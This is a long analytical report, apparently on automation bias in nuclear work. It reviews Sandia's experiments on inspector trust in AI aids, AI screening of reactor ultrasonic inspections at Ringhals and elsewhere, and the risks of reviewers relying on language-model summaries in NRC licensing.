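Sandia is also building Inspecta, a digital assistant for inspectors in the field, which went from a design concept in 2021 to a prototype by 2024. *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning and Robotics to Support International Nuclear Safeguards* (Smartt, Dorawa and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an app that runs on an ordinary smartphone without an internet connection. It takes notes, answers spoken questions from stored documents, and reads the numbers on seals and containers through the phone's camera. A four-legged robot may eventually collect some of these numbers by itself.

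To examine a seal, an inspector normally compares its number and the container's number with a paper list, looks for signs of tampering, and pulls on the wire to make sure it is properly attached. Inspecta compares the numbers and automatically marks the seal as examined. Its developers say it should complement inspectors, not replace them. But the mark shows only that the phone has read a number, and a hurried inspector might take it to mean that someone has also checked the wire.

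*Trust Factors in Voice User Interfaces for International Nuclear Safeguards Inspectors* (Coram, Divis and colleagues, 2024) reports two related experiments with a simulated assistant called VAL, which, unlike the prototype, gave an opinion on tampering. Participants looked at a picture of a seal while VAL read out its number and reported either normal wear or signs of tampering. They then decided whether to keep the seal or to remove and replace it. The experiments had 237 and 158 online participants, who each judged 75 seals and earned $6 plus three cents for each correct answer.

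VAL was right about tampering on 80% of the seals. It missed five of the 25 that showed tampering and raised false alarms on ten of the other 50. On eight further seals, it correctly reported normal wear but read out the wrong number, and participants were supposed to notice this and remove the seal.

When VAL was wrong about tampering, participants followed it about a third of the time, even though they could see the seal, earned money for correct answers and didn't especially trust VAL. On average they rated its reliability lower than it was. In the letter experiments, too, more than twice as many master workers underestimated the aid's accuracy as overestimated it. Low trust evidently doesn't guarantee careful checking. Overestimating the aid's accuracy did matter, at least for people whose aid was right half the time. Those who overestimated it judged 67% of the aid's errors correctly,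 compared with 85% for those who estimated it correctly.

Some participants also heard how confident VAL was about a sign of tampering, such as "70% confidence". These participants were less likely to follow VAL when it was wrong about tampering, so the ratings did help with that kind of error. But participants often missed the wrong seal numbers, and those who received confidence ratings, or a description of where the tampering was, missed more of them. VAL gave these details only when it reported tampering, and the wrong numbers occurred only when it didn't, so the details couldn't have distracted anyone at the moment of the error. Participants seem to have learned from them that the whole task was about scratches. In a real inspection, a wrong number could mean that someone has replaced the seal, so an inspectorate wouldn't want people to get better at finding scratches if they also missed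 more wrong numbers.

A later pair of experiments tested whether the assistant should propose examining a seal again. In the first, described in *Second Chances* (2026), VAL either suggested a repeat examination, required one, or did neither. Participants who heard suggestions trusted VAL more and made better decisions about seals that VAL had correctly reported as untouched. They also spent longer on its false alarms. These results do not show that they found more of the tampering that VAL had missed, which would be a better reason to adopt the feature.

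The second experiment tested checks of material instead of seals. VAL read out a container's number and a detector's result, and the participant compared them with a written list of what the state had declared. Gastelum, Divis and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in a Safeguards Voice User Interface*, explain that VAL was harder to check here because participants heard the measurement but couldn't see it, so they had to rely on VAL for part of the evidence. In the seal task, they could usually ignore VAL and judge the picture for themselves.

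Preliminary results from 2024 showed no significant difference in trust between participants who could repeat a measurement and those who couldn't. Telling people about the container's history, such as an earlier measurement or a record of being difficult to measure, didn't make a large difference either. In the 2026 results, participants responded faster and complied more often when VAL recommended a new measurement. That is useful if the recommendations are good, but if VAL misheard, misread or miscalculated a value and the result matched the declaration, nothing would prompt VAL to recommend a new measurement or the participant to question the value. Repeating the measurement with the same detector also wouldn't reveal a constant error in that detector. An inspector in that position needs a separate source, even if it is only the detector's own screen.

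### How real inspectors might differ

Some features of these experiments probably made participants perform worse than real inspectors would. Most participants worked online for a few dollars, and Matzen and colleagues call their low motivation a major limitation. Inspectors have a professional reputation to protect and know what a missed diversion could mean. The large gap between master workers and other workers on identical images shows how much the results depend on who takes part. Research on rare targets also suggests that motivated people miss fewer of them. Inspectors are therefore likely to accept far fewer obvious false alarms than the second group in the table, though motivation helps less when someone has searched carefully and found nothing.

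Inspectors also have information that Sandia's participants lacked. They can look at the pictures taken before and after a suspicious one and compare them with the operator's declaration. The experiments had few experts, which probably also exaggerates errors on familiar objects, though it may not on unfamiliar ones. Sandia has no counterpart to a German experiment that tested inspection trainees for over-reliance, and its few cooling-tower experts worked with photographs and had no report to sign afterwards.

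The high frequency of targets biases the results in the opposite direction, perhaps by more. A T appeared in 60% of the images, and a third of the seals showed tampering. Even the most accurate aid in the letter task made a mistake on one image in 20. Surveillance reviewers see relevant events far less often and might not encounter a miss by good software for months, so they have less reason to keep searching. The experiments probably overstate how well these reviewers would find events the software missed.

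The sessions were also short. Unaided viewers took about five seconds per image on average, or ten minutes for the whole task, and the seal trials lasted between 15 and 30 minutes. Participants had little time to get bored or to develop the trust that builds up over a year of correct results, and they had no other work competing for their attention. With longer use, inspectors might learn where their software tends to fail, but only if they found out when they had missed something. Sandia's participants received no feedback in the letter task, and an inspector who never opens the unflagged images gets none about the software's misses.

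Finally, the researchers matched the images so that the Ts the simulated aid left unmarked were no harder to see than the ones it marked. Real software tends to fail on images that are also hard for people, so inspectors would face a harder search than Sandia's participants did.

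## What has happened in reactor inspections screened by AI?

The first qualified ultrasonic inspection of a nuclear plant to use AI screening took place at Ringhals in Sweden in June 2025. The analysts rechecked all the data at first, but within several days they trusted the software. The published accounts report no missed flaws, but they also don't say whether the inspected parts contained any real flaws, so the analysts may never have had a chance to see the software miss one. Analysts working without AI also make mistakes, and had already overlooked cracks at two American plants.

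### What analysts missed without AI

Both American cases concerned the reactor head, the thick steel lid of a pressurised water reactor. Dozens of metal tubes, called penetrations, pass through the lid so that operators can control the reaction. A motor-driven probe scans the tubes with ultrasound and records the echoes. Analysts read the recording afterwards, and investigators can go back to it as evidence. *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants* (Sanquist and Harrison, 2021), a study for the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes what investigators found.

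In May 2013, a review of the previous year's data from the Shearon Harris nuclear plant in North Carolina revealed a signal 0.26 inches (about 7 mm) long that the analysts had missed. Nobody had independently reviewed the data before then. A root cause analysis concluded that the signal was hard to detect and largely cleared the plant's operator. The NRC's inspection report cited cramped quarters, noise, distraction and fatigue from long working hours.

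At Palisades, in Michigan, a visual inspection in November 2018 found that the reactor head was leaking. A crack in one of the tubes had grown for 12 years. Analysts had recorded its signal in earlier inspections but attributed it to the shape of the tube. Their training had focused on cracks in the outer surface, and they didn't believe one could start on the inside. They also compared each inspection only with the one before it, so they missed growth that a longer series would have shown, and here, too, there was no independent review.

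Sanquist and Harrison write that both flaws were clearly visible when people reviewed the data later. Hindsight makes that judgement easier, since a reviewer who knows there is a leak will look harder than an analyst at the end of a night shift. But both plants had used procedures that had qualified for finding such flaws, so passing a test evidently didn't ensure that people would find them during an outage.

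AI screening is better suited to the problem at Shearon Harris than to the one at Palisades. Software doesn't get tired, so it could have drawn attention to a signal that nobody noticed. At Palisades, people had noticed the signal and explained it away, so a flag would have sent it back to analysts who still believed such a crack was impossible.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that does research for the power industry, has tested its screening model on a similar case. According to its October 2022 technical brief, analysts at an American plant had overlooked or misjudged cracks on the inside of tubes in several successive inspections. The brief doesn't name the plant, but the description resembles Palisades. The model flagged 13% of the data, including every flawed region in every inspection. Analysts using it would have had to look at the cracks again, though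 they might still have dismissed them.

### How the software screens a reactor head

A reactor head has 60 to 80 penetrations, and their ultrasonic scans run to about four miles. A suspicious signal may occupy a quarter of an inch of this (EPRI Journal, *From Hours to Minutes*, 2025). Analysts work through the scans click by click, in shifts around the clock, while the plant waits to restart.

The inspection uses time-of-flight diffraction. One part of the probe sends a pulse of sound and another receives it. Some of the sound travels directly between them just below the surface. The tip of a crack scatters some of the rest, which appears as an arc in the image. EPRI and Trueflaw, a Finnish company, trained a model to recognise these arcs, as well as breaks in the direct wave, which usually indicate a crack on the inside of the tube.

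Few real flaws were available to train the model on. The data came from retired reactor heads, new heads and test blocks, supplemented with artificially generated "virtual flaws". The original recordings contained only cracks running along the tube, so the model's training relied on virtual flaws for cracks running around it. Those cracks are especially dangerous because they could sever the tube.

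An analyst copies the recording to a small computer that runs the model, and no data leaves the plant. The computer returns a report that highlights suspicious regions, and the analyst decides whether each one shows a flaw.

A field trial at an American plant in early 2022 provides the best published evidence of how much less data the analyst has to read. EPRI's team worked in parallel with the plant's usual inspection company, and the two communicated only through the plant's staff. The model initially flagged about 5% of the data from the previous outage. A harmless feature at the ends of the tubes caused many of these flags, so the team retrained the model on site with three of the plant's files, which reduced the share to 2%. The new inspection covered 78 penetrations, and the model again flagged about 2% of the data, leaving 463 feet to review out of 4.4 miles. The review took about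 four minutes per penetration. EPRI reports that the results matched those of the conventional inspection.

That is good evidence that the model didn't miss anything the conventional analysts found. It can't show whether both teams missed the same flaw, and EPRI doesn't say how many relevant signals there were. The on-site retraining is also hard to repeat in an official inspection, because a qualified model has to stay unchanged and adjusting it during an outage would invalidate the qualification.

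Estimates of the time saved vary, but all are large. EPRI's analyst thought that reviewing the previous outage's data would have taken nearly three days without the tool, compared with four hours with it. EPRI's *Applying Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a guide for plant owners, mentions a case in which a review went from four days to about four hours.

### What qualification requires

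American utilities introduced performance tests for ultrasonic inspection after a loss of confidence in human inspectors. EPRI Journal (2026) reports that examiners had missed flaws that later caused leaks, and that regulators were close to forcing plants to shut down until they repaired or replaced the affected parts. EPRI, the NRC and the owners of boiling water reactors responded with a joint programme of training and testing.

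In Europe, guidance on AI comes from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), whose members include plant operators and inspection companies. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) considers several ways to divide the work between a person and the software. The person can analyse all the data before the software screens it independently, or analyse all of it with the software's alerts in view. The person can also read only the areas the software flags, in which case, ENIQ says, the model takes over responsibility for the rest. Finally, the software can do the whole analysis alone.

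"Responsibility" here can only mean the job of finding flaws, since a model can't answer to a regulator. Still, the guidance is unusually frank that people might never look at the unflagged data. It therefore recommends that qualification of a screening model focus on whether the model detects and locates flaws.

ENIQ concludes that qualification is necessary however a plant uses the model. Even if the software is meant only as a second check, its results may influence people's own analysis. By contrast, EPRI's 2022 brief lists several uses that need no qualification, such as helping a utility's staff check the work of its inspection contractor. ENIQ's caution seems justified here, because staff who check only the regions selected by an unqualified tool could approve a contractor's report without seeing a crack that both the tool and the contractor had missed.

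The software must be "frozen" before the test, meaning it has stopped learning. Conventional qualification often validates the procedure in an open trial, where inspectors know the flaws, and tests the people in a blind trial. For AI, ENIQ recommends a single blind trial on data the developers have never seen. This guards against overfitting, where a model does well on familiar examples but fails on new ones. Test designers normally include flaws that are hard to detect for physical reasons, such as a poor angle for the sound. With AI, they may also need to include flaw types that were scarce in the training data.

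ENIQ's strongest argument for AI is consistency. People perform differently in a test and on a night shift, as the American cases suggest, while a frozen model should perform in the plant as it did in the test. But this holds only if the plant's data resembles the test data. ENIQ suggests monitoring the rate of false calls (false alarms) as an early warning. Inspection data contains far more harmless signals than flaws, so a model given unfamiliar data will probably make more false calls before anyone notices a missed flaw.

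EPRI's results fit this idea. The model flagged 13% of the data from the plant with the overlooked cracks, compared with under 1% of the unflawed data from a new reactor head. Most of the plant's data came from a scanning arrangement that was rare in the training data, but the real cracks also account for some of the difference. In May 2026, ENIQ (2026) added the AI guidance to the list of recommended practices in its general methodology.

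### Ringhals, step by step

Vattenfall, the Swedish utility that runs Ringhals, wanted to shorten its outages, so it decided to have the software screen all the data before any analyst looked at it. Leif Esp, the EPRI manager who worked with Vattenfall, called this "kind of an aggressive first step". The fullest account of what followed is in EPRI Journal, whose publisher helped develop the tool and wants other plants to adopt it.

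The developers froze the model so that it would always give the same output for the same data. Ringhals had no suitable test pieces, so EPRI sent metal sections it had made for American inspections, with known flaws. The Swedish Qualification Centre, which is responsible for such approvals, examined and accepted the pieces. The inspection method then had to pass an open qualification, on pieces that inspectors could study in advance, and a blind one, on pieces whose flaws they didn't know.

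In the blind qualification, the software had to flag every flaw before the analysts could begin. EPRI had explained the reason for such a rule in 2022. If a procedure requires 100% detection and the analyst reviews only flagged regions, a single miss by the software makes it impossible to pass. The software flagged every flaw. The analysts then received the flagged areas and access to the rest of the data, and Esp says everyone who took the test passed.

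The software was first used in an actual inspection on 3 June 2025, according to *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*, a news item from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing. The inspection company was Wesdyne. Vattenfall used the software in two consecutive outages, on two of the plant's reactors. During the first, the analysts didn't trust the model and reviewed all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident that it wasn't missing anything. In the second outage, the utility "fully leveraged" the AI from the start, according to EPRI Journal.

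It is not clear whether the analysts in that second outage reviewed all the data with the flags in view or only the flagged regions. The time savings suggest they reviewed only the flagged regions, and so does Trueflaw's *Nuclear Industry First AI Powered Ultrasonic Inspection in Ringhals, Sweden* (2025), which describes experts reviewing the highlighted areas and making the final decisions. Outside the nuclear industry, the inspection company Dekra has used AI on ultrasonic data from hollow axles since 2019, and Virkkunen (2025), who heads Trueflaw, notes in a presentation that the inspector looks only at the places the software indicates.

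### What the analysts' trust rested on

The analysts had evidence that the software was reliable. It had flagged every flaw in the blind test, and its results had agreed with several days of full human review.

The value of the agreement depends on how many real flaws the reactor heads contained, and neither EPRI nor Trueflaw gives a number. If there were none, the software had nothing to miss. If there were three and it flagged them all, its miss rate could still have been as high as 63%, by the same calculation that gives the "rule of three" for larger samples. The analysts could also see from the recheck how the model treated borderline signals, such as interference from a weld, and whether it left out any that they would have wanted to examine. That would give an experienced analyst some reason for confidence, but it doesn't measure how often the model misses cracks.

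The analysts' own review may also have been less independent than it sounds. If they saw the flags before rereading the data, they may have paid less attention to the unflagged parts, as participants did in Sandia's experiments. EPRI's account doesn't give the order in which they worked.

The blind test is better evidence, because the qualification body knew where the flaws were. EPRI hasn't published how many flaws there were at Ringhals. Before the blind test, EPRI had run the model on more than five times the data an American procedure qualification requires, and the model flagged every flawed region. It also flagged 13% to 59% of that data. Much of that high rate is because the test pieces contained so many flaws, but a model that flags more than half of a dataset is more likely to include every flaw than one that flags the 2% seen in the field.

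More fundamentally, the test did not show whether human review guards against the software's misses. The software had to flag every flaw before the analysts began, so the unflagged data contained none. The analysts had access to all the data, but they showed only that they could recognise flaws the software had flagged. Passing is still strong evidence about the software and about people working with correct flags.

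This was a reasonable way to approve the method. A regulator who doubts that people will catch the software's misses should require the software to pass by itself, as the Swedish procedure did. But the safety case for unflagged data then depends on the model. The confidence analysts gain from a few days of uneventful agreement with it adds little to that case, and may lead them to stop looking at the unflagged data, which is the only data that could prove them wrong.

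### A test by the regulator's laboratory

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which does research for the NRC, independently tested a commercial Trueflaw model. This model was different from the one used at Ringhals and was intended for dissimilar metal welds, which join pipes and nozzles made of different metals. For *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) scanned sample welds from both sides. Most of the flaws were cracks produced by repeated heating and cooling. A senior ultrasonic inspector compared each of the software's calls with the known flaws.

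The model detected 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies 40 chances to find one. The laboratory's 95% bounds for detection ran from about 81% to 99%. Its results list a precision of 0.44, meaning that only 44% of the model's calls were correct. They also give a "false call probability" of 44%, but this probably isn't the share of calls that were false, which would be 56% at that precision. With 37 correct calls, a precision of 0.44 implies about 47 false ones, and the accuracy score in the presentation fits this reading too. An analyst would therefore have had to reject more than one false call for each real flaw, and also sort through repeated marks on the same flaw, which the count leaves out.

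Elen reports in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* that a later version of the software found every flaw but made more false calls. That is the better tradeoff for a screening tool, since misses are harder to correct than false calls. Even if a tool found all the flaws in a test of 40, its true miss rate could still be up to about 7%. The laboratory scored the software alone, so its results don't show how well analysts would handle the extra false calls at the end of a long shift.

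One of the experimental models that Elen and colleagues describe was trained on data from a steel plate with saw cuts, then tested on data from a pipe section with cracks. It missed all 128 flawed samples but made no false calls on the 352 unflawed ones, so its overall accuracy was 73%. An inspector who relied on ENIQ's early warning would have seen nothing unusual. This was a simple research model, not a qualified product, but it shows how badly a change of material and flaw type can affect performance. It also shows that a model can have a low false-call rate while detecting no flaws, so someone has to test it on known flaws as well.

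NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists a two-day meeting with industry in January 2026 that included presentations on AI-assisted inspection of reactor heads, a protocol for qualifying AI, and "Human Factors and AI for NDE". The agenda (NRC, 2026) assigned the human factors talk to industry, while the NRC and its laboratories reported on software tests and the NRC's view of AI in inspections. At the end of June, PNNL's *The Nuclear Materials Check-Up* (2026) reported that the laboratory was still evaluating an AI tool for screening ultrasonic data. The laboratory expected inspectors to save significant time by focusing only on relevant signals, but the article gave no new detection rates.

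### What trainees did with an automated report

Automated analysis is older in eddy-current inspection than in ultrasonics. In an eddy-current test, a coil induces electric currents in metal, and a flaw disturbs them. Plants use the method on the thin tubes of steam generators, where hot water from the reactor heats a separate supply of water to make steam. EPRI describes automated analysis as already available for these tubes, and Elen and colleagues say it supports human inspectors in current examinations. The nuclear industry had experience with flaw-finding software well before Ringhals.

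That experience may have led to too much confidence. *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016), a Berlin doctoral thesis, began with a risk assessment of methods for inspecting the canisters that will hold spent nuclear fuel underground. Participants rated the risk of human failure lower for eddy-current testing than for other methods because they trusted its software. Bertović notes that such software had detected 99% of artificial flaws in one study, but these had simple shapes, and real flaws can be harder to find.

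She then tested how well people check an automated report. Seventy trainees in materials inspection, none of whom had evaluated data before, received half an hour of training. Each got seven eddy-current images of a canister weld, containing 36 real flaws, and a report listing flaws and their sizes. Bertović had prepared the report but presented it as the output of an automated system. It contained seven errors: three missed flaws, two wrong sizes and two false alarms. The trainees had to check and correct the report. She excluded two who had apparently misunderstood the task and analysed the results of the other 68.

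| Type of error | In the automated report | Accepted by the average trainee | In the average report after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed flaw | 3 | 1.75 | 2.06 |
| Wrong size | 2 | 0.97 | 4.82 |
| False alarm | 2 | 1.07 | 1.47 |

On average, the trainees left about half of the planted errors uncorrected, and every trainee accepted at least one. Their checking still reduced missed flaws and false alarms, but it made the measurements worse because the trainees changed many sizes that had been correct. A flaw's size helps determine whether it is critical. Human review can add errors as well as remove them, so a plant that counts only corrected mistakes would overlook the new ones.

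Bertović recorded how 44 of the trainees worked on screen. Only 57% zoomed in on all 36 flaws, and 39% measured all of them. Trainees who checked less accepted more of the software's misses. Skipping checks may have caused these errors, though less capable trainees might both check less and overlook more. Half of the participants had read that the system was "almost always correct" and the other half that it was "not always correct", but this made no difference to how they rated it. More risk-averse trainees accepted more of the software's wrong sizes and false alarms, perhaps because some felt that agreeing with it was the safe choice.

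The experiment is limited as evidence about qualified analysts. No group worked without the automated report, so the experiment can't show how many of the flaws the trainees would have missed anyway. The participants were beginners using unfamiliar software, and the report had seven errors in fewer than 40 entries, far more than a qualified system should produce. That many errors, however, gave them a good reason to stay alert. Qualified analysts should recognise flaws better, but, as in Sandia's experiments, a short session can't show how carefully anyone checks after a year of correct reports.

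Newer tools could also erode analysts' skills. *Human Factors in Non Destructive Testing* (Bertović, 2025) lists loss of skill among the challenges of AI in inspection. An analyst who sees only the flagged 2% of the data gets little practice at noticing a faint signal in the rest. ASNT acknowledges in *Certifying the Human in the Age of the Algorithm* that existing frameworks for certifying inspectors were not designed for tools that assist with interpretation or perform it.

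### Blind double reading

Neither Shearon Harris nor Palisades had an independent review, and Sanquist and Harrison recommend one. They interviewed seven experienced examiners from three of the four main companies that perform these inspections in the United States. One company already had two analysts read the same data at the same time as standard practice. Neither knew the other's result until both had finished and compared findings.

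This is stricter than many so-called second checks. Bertović criticises the practice of calling a supervisor's review of an inspector's report the "four-eyes principle". The supervisor starts from what the inspector found, much as an analyst using AI starts from what the AI flagged. She cites a 1986 survey in which 66% of inspectors thought they were unlikely to find a flaw that another inspector had missed. Inspectors who expect this have little reason to search carefully.

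Her own experiments were more encouraging. Trainees who believed that someone would check their work afterwards tried as hard as those working alone. In a second experiment, trainees checked the results of a supposedly experienced inspector and found more flaws than he had. Bertović suspects that they tried harder because his results were obviously poor. She had planted nine errors, and the data turned out to contain 13. A second reader may be less vigilant when the first is usually right, as a good inspector or a qualified model normally is.

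EPRI argues that AI makes independent review practical. *Applying AI in the Nuclear Industry* (Czeszumska, 2025) takes the causes of missed flaws from *Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination* (Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues, 2022) and presents AI as a way to apply the remedies. Reviewing a penetration takes two minutes with AI and 90 minutes of focused work without it. For a head with 78 penetrations, that is about 2.6 hours instead of 117, so adding a second analyst would take little extra time.

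But if both analysts read only the flagged regions, neither will see a crack that the software missed. A plant could instead have one analyst read all the data without the flags and use the software as the second reader. The analyst and the software could then each catch some of the cracks the other missed. Checking the flags would add about 2% to the analyst's time, by EPRI's figures, but the plant would lose almost all the time savings that Vattenfall wanted.

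Palisades shows why it also matters who the second reader is. Another analyst with the same training would probably have shared the belief that cracks couldn't start on the inside of the tube. Software trained on examples of such cracks would have flagged the signal anyway, but a person would still have had to accept that it was a crack.

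## Does slow review of documents protect against over-reliance?

Slow review protects against over-reliance only if reviewers spend some of the extra time on the original documents. A reviewer with months to assess a reactor application can check far more than someone with five seconds to judge an image, but can also spend those months working from summaries without opening the documents behind them. Nobody appears to have measured how often nuclear reviewers do this, or whether they do it more after a year with a reliable tool.

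### What analysts and regulators use in 2026

In August 2025 the NRC launched SimplifAI, an internal chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents instead of the web, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). In January 2026 the NRC's inventory, *How We Are Using AI*, listed SimplifAI and Microsoft's Copilot as deployed, and ChatGPT Enterprise, Google's Gemini and a government service that offers several models as "pre-deployment". Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer, said in March that most uses were pilots. Since an executive order in September 2026, the agency has been replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but its web page *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that both terms refer to the same technology.

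The clearest example of SimplifAI in safety work is the review of power uprates, which are requests to run a reactor at higher power. According to Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, such a review covers about 120 technical areas and involves 17 NRC branches, and the agency wants to finish it in less than 12 months. One version of SimplifAI helps project managers summarise an application and check that nothing required is missing. It also sorts the application's sections into three bins for a graded review, in which some sections get closer attention than others. For technical reviewers, the NRC was testing prompts that compare an application with earlier ones and check it against questions the agency has asked before.

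ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB enters brave new world of generative AI for safety* (2026) reports that the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites, issued a directive in December 2025 on how it may use generative AI.

It is less clear whether the IAEA uses language models. In 2024, they were still a proposal for its open-source analysts. Parada and colleagues pointed out that the analysts searched for specific words and could miss relevant papers that used other terms. Language models can search by meaning. According to an undated account on Citizen Portal, Rafael Grossi has said that AI helps filter and order open sources while people draw the conclusions. That description would fit either a language model or a much simpler ranking program.

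Argonne National Laboratory's *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models* describes tests of how well models identify places mentioned in open-source text. Ambiguous place names, vague descriptions and misinformation often reduce accuracy, so the team also tested corrections based on authoritative geographic data.

### Why a summary is harder to check than an image

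When software puts a box around the wrong object in a photograph, the reviewer can see the object and reject the box. A summary doesn't show the reviewer the evidence, and it reads just as smoothly when it leaves out an important fact.

Suppose a model condenses 300 pages of a safety submission into one page with ten citations. A reviewer might take five minutes to follow each citation and read the text around it, or 50 minutes in all. This should expose most invented or misread facts, but none of the citations will lead to a fact that the summary omits. To find that, the reviewer has to know what ought to be there or read all 300 pages, which would take ten hours at two minutes a page. By contrast, participants in Sandia's image experiments could search a whole image in seconds.

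A genuine citation may not support the claim attached to it. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy announced a test of Gordian, Everstar's tool, which turned preliminary safety documents for a gas-cooled reactor into a chapter of an NRC licence application. Gordian cites its sources, and an expert found the chapter consistent with a first complete draft. But Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that the distinction between a parameter's safety limits and its operating ranges needed improvement. In a hypothetical case, a source gives 750°C as the top of the coolant's normal range, and the draft presents it as the safety limit. The number and page reference are both correct, so a reviewer who only confirms that the page contains "750" will approve the error.

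### A safety summary that leaves out the river

This invented example uses the kind of review Nakanishi describes. A plant applies to raise its power by 10%. After a serious accident, a large pool inside the plant would absorb heat from the reactor, and heat exchangers would pass that heat to river water. The emergency pumps draw from the pool and may fail if it gets hotter than 96°C.

At its hottest, the pool gains heat as fast as the heat exchangers remove it. Its temperature is then roughly

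T_pool = T_river + Q/K

Here Q is the rate at which heat enters the pool, and K measures how well the heat exchangers work. Suppose Q/K is 58°C at the old power and 64°C at the new one. The application assumes that the river is never warmer than 29°C, so the peak rises from 87°C to 93°C, which is still below the limit.

The AI summary gives the pool's peak temperature as 93°C, below the 96°C limit, and cites the correct page. It omits the assumption about the river's temperature. If the river reaches 33°C in a hot summer, the pool would peak at 97°C, above the limit. At the plant's old power level, the peak with the river that warm would have been 91°C, so earlier reviewers had little reason to worry about this assumption.

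A model could follow the reviewer's instructions fully and still leave out the river. Nakanishi's sample prompt for project managers is for a one-page, plain-language summary of the current licence, the proposed changes, the requested completion date, and the reasons for the changes and their effects. It doesn't cover the assumptions behind the safety analysis. That omission is reasonable for a briefing document, but the summary would be a poor basis for deciding that the cooling analysis needs only a light review.

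A specialist in reactor cooling would probably ask about the river anyway. SimplifAI might also help if the NRC had asked another plant the same question and the tool retrieved that question. The assumption would be safe if the operating licence required the plant to shut down when the river exceeds 29°C, but someone would still have to check the licence, and nothing in the summary suggests doing so.

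Several layers of review do little good unless some of the reviewers go back to the application. If they all read only the same summary, they all miss any fact it leaves out.

### What time protects and what it may wear away

Adam Stein works for the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that supports nuclear energy. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026), he argues that slow regulatory review reduces some dangers of automation bias but creates others. He considers the central question to be "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?"

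He sees three advantages in slow review. Reviewers have less need for quick, intuitive judgements, later layers of review can catch errors that earlier ones missed, and having to write down reasons makes people engage with the evidence. But reviewers can lose the last advantage if they copy the AI's reasoning into the record, because the file would then contain a full justification that no person had worked out.

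The dangers he describes grow with use. Reviewers get used to a tool that is usually right, and begin to assume there is no problem when it flags nothing. They let it handle submissions too long to absorb in full. As they do fewer checks by hand, they lose the skill to recognise when the tool is wrong. Responsibility also spreads across the team until each person assumes that someone else has checked. A poor tool is less dangerous in this respect, because the agency would notice its mistakes and stop using it.

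Stein is open about how little direct evidence exists for nuclear document review. The table shows what he cites for each point.

| Stein's point | Support he cites | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Time reduces hasty judgement | Experiments on risky choices | Decision research |
| Several layers can catch errors | NRC guidance on staged review | Nuclear regulation, but not a measurement |
| Written reasons improve judgement | None, only an argument | None |
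| Reviewers get used to a reliable tool | Two research reviews | Healthcare, aviation and laboratory tasks |
| Unused skills decline | A research review | Mainly aviation and laboratory tasks |
| Teams diffuse responsibility | Experiments with a computer aid | Simulated flying |

The evidence that more time helps is weak. In one of the experiments Stein cites, time pressure had little effect when people could only gain, though it did affect choices involving losses. The participants were also choosing between gambles, which is very different from reading a safety analysis.

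His claims about what happens over months are also extrapolations, but plausible. At Ringhals, ultrasonic analysts came to trust their software within days, partly with good reason. Skill loss among document reviewers would be harder to notice, because an agency could keep issuing decisions on schedule even as fewer of its staff could do the analysis unaided.

Stein's paper also shows why checking a citation can require knowledge of the field. It cites Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's study of accountability for the finding that teams do no better than individuals, but the experiment with two-person crews appeared in a separate paper by the group. The finding is real, and the mistake does no harm here. But a reader could easily miss it, because the cited article exists, is by the right people and covers nearly the right subject.

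Stein also notes that the NRC's guidance asks plant operators to justify what they automate and to show that people can take over when the automation fails, but does not cover how the agency's own staff review applications. He wants the NRC to apply the same discipline to those reviews, with controls including having staff form an initial judgement before they see the AI's.

### When software suggests how secret a document is

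Sandia has run the closest available experiments on expert document review. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) reports on a study of derivative classifiers, technical experts who compare documents with an official guide to decide whether they contain classified information. If a classifier misses a classified passage, weapons secrets could be released.

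In the first experiment, 14 people judged 24 excerpts about a weapon system, each about ten lines long. Sixteen of the excerpts were classified. Half the excerpts came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none. Some suggestions appeared as the output of a machine-learning program and others as that of a program that applied rules from the guide.

Correct suggestions helped people tell classified from unclassified text, but wrong ones made them less accurate than they were with no suggestion. In the most dangerous case, a classified excerpt came with a suggestion, supposedly from the machine-learning program, that it was unclassified, supported by a list of key terms, highlighting and a score. Accuracy on those excerpts was 25% lower than with no suggestion. Sandia published only relative changes, for security reasons, so the actual share of missed excerpts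 is unknown.

When the rule-based program wrongly suggested "unclassified", it showed no supporting detail, and accuracy did not fall significantly. Stites and colleagues conclude that people defer more to a wrong suggestion when it comes with more information. This is plausible, but the more and less detailed suggestions came from different programs, and each participant saw only four classified excerpts with a wrong suggestion, split between the two programs. The study had 14 participants, too few to rule out a moderate drop in accuracy with the rule-based program.

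The second experiment was closer to real work. Seven people read complete documents of up to 113 pages at their own pace, with an interactive copy of the guide. Each finished between 5 and 14 documents. On classified documents, correct suggestions doubled their accuracy and cut their time by 42% compared with no suggestion. An agency that refuses its classifiers a good tool may therefore make them much slower and less accurate.

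The effect of wrong suggestions was unclear. Average accuracy with them was 14% higher than without help, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 85% lower to 113% higher. The researchers did no significance tests because the sample was so small. These results do not show that full documents and more time protected people from the software's errors.

The confidence ratings are more worrying, because people who accepted a wrong suggestion on a classified document were more confident than those who correctly rejected one. An agency that sends a second reader only the cases the first reader doubts would tend to miss these errors. This result comes from the same seven people, so it needs confirmation.

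Neither experiment tested months of use. Wrong suggestions were also much more common than they should be with a good tool, and participants could not consult colleagues as real classifiers can. These conditions probably made participants more alert to errors but less able to resolve them.

### The dispute over AI in licensing

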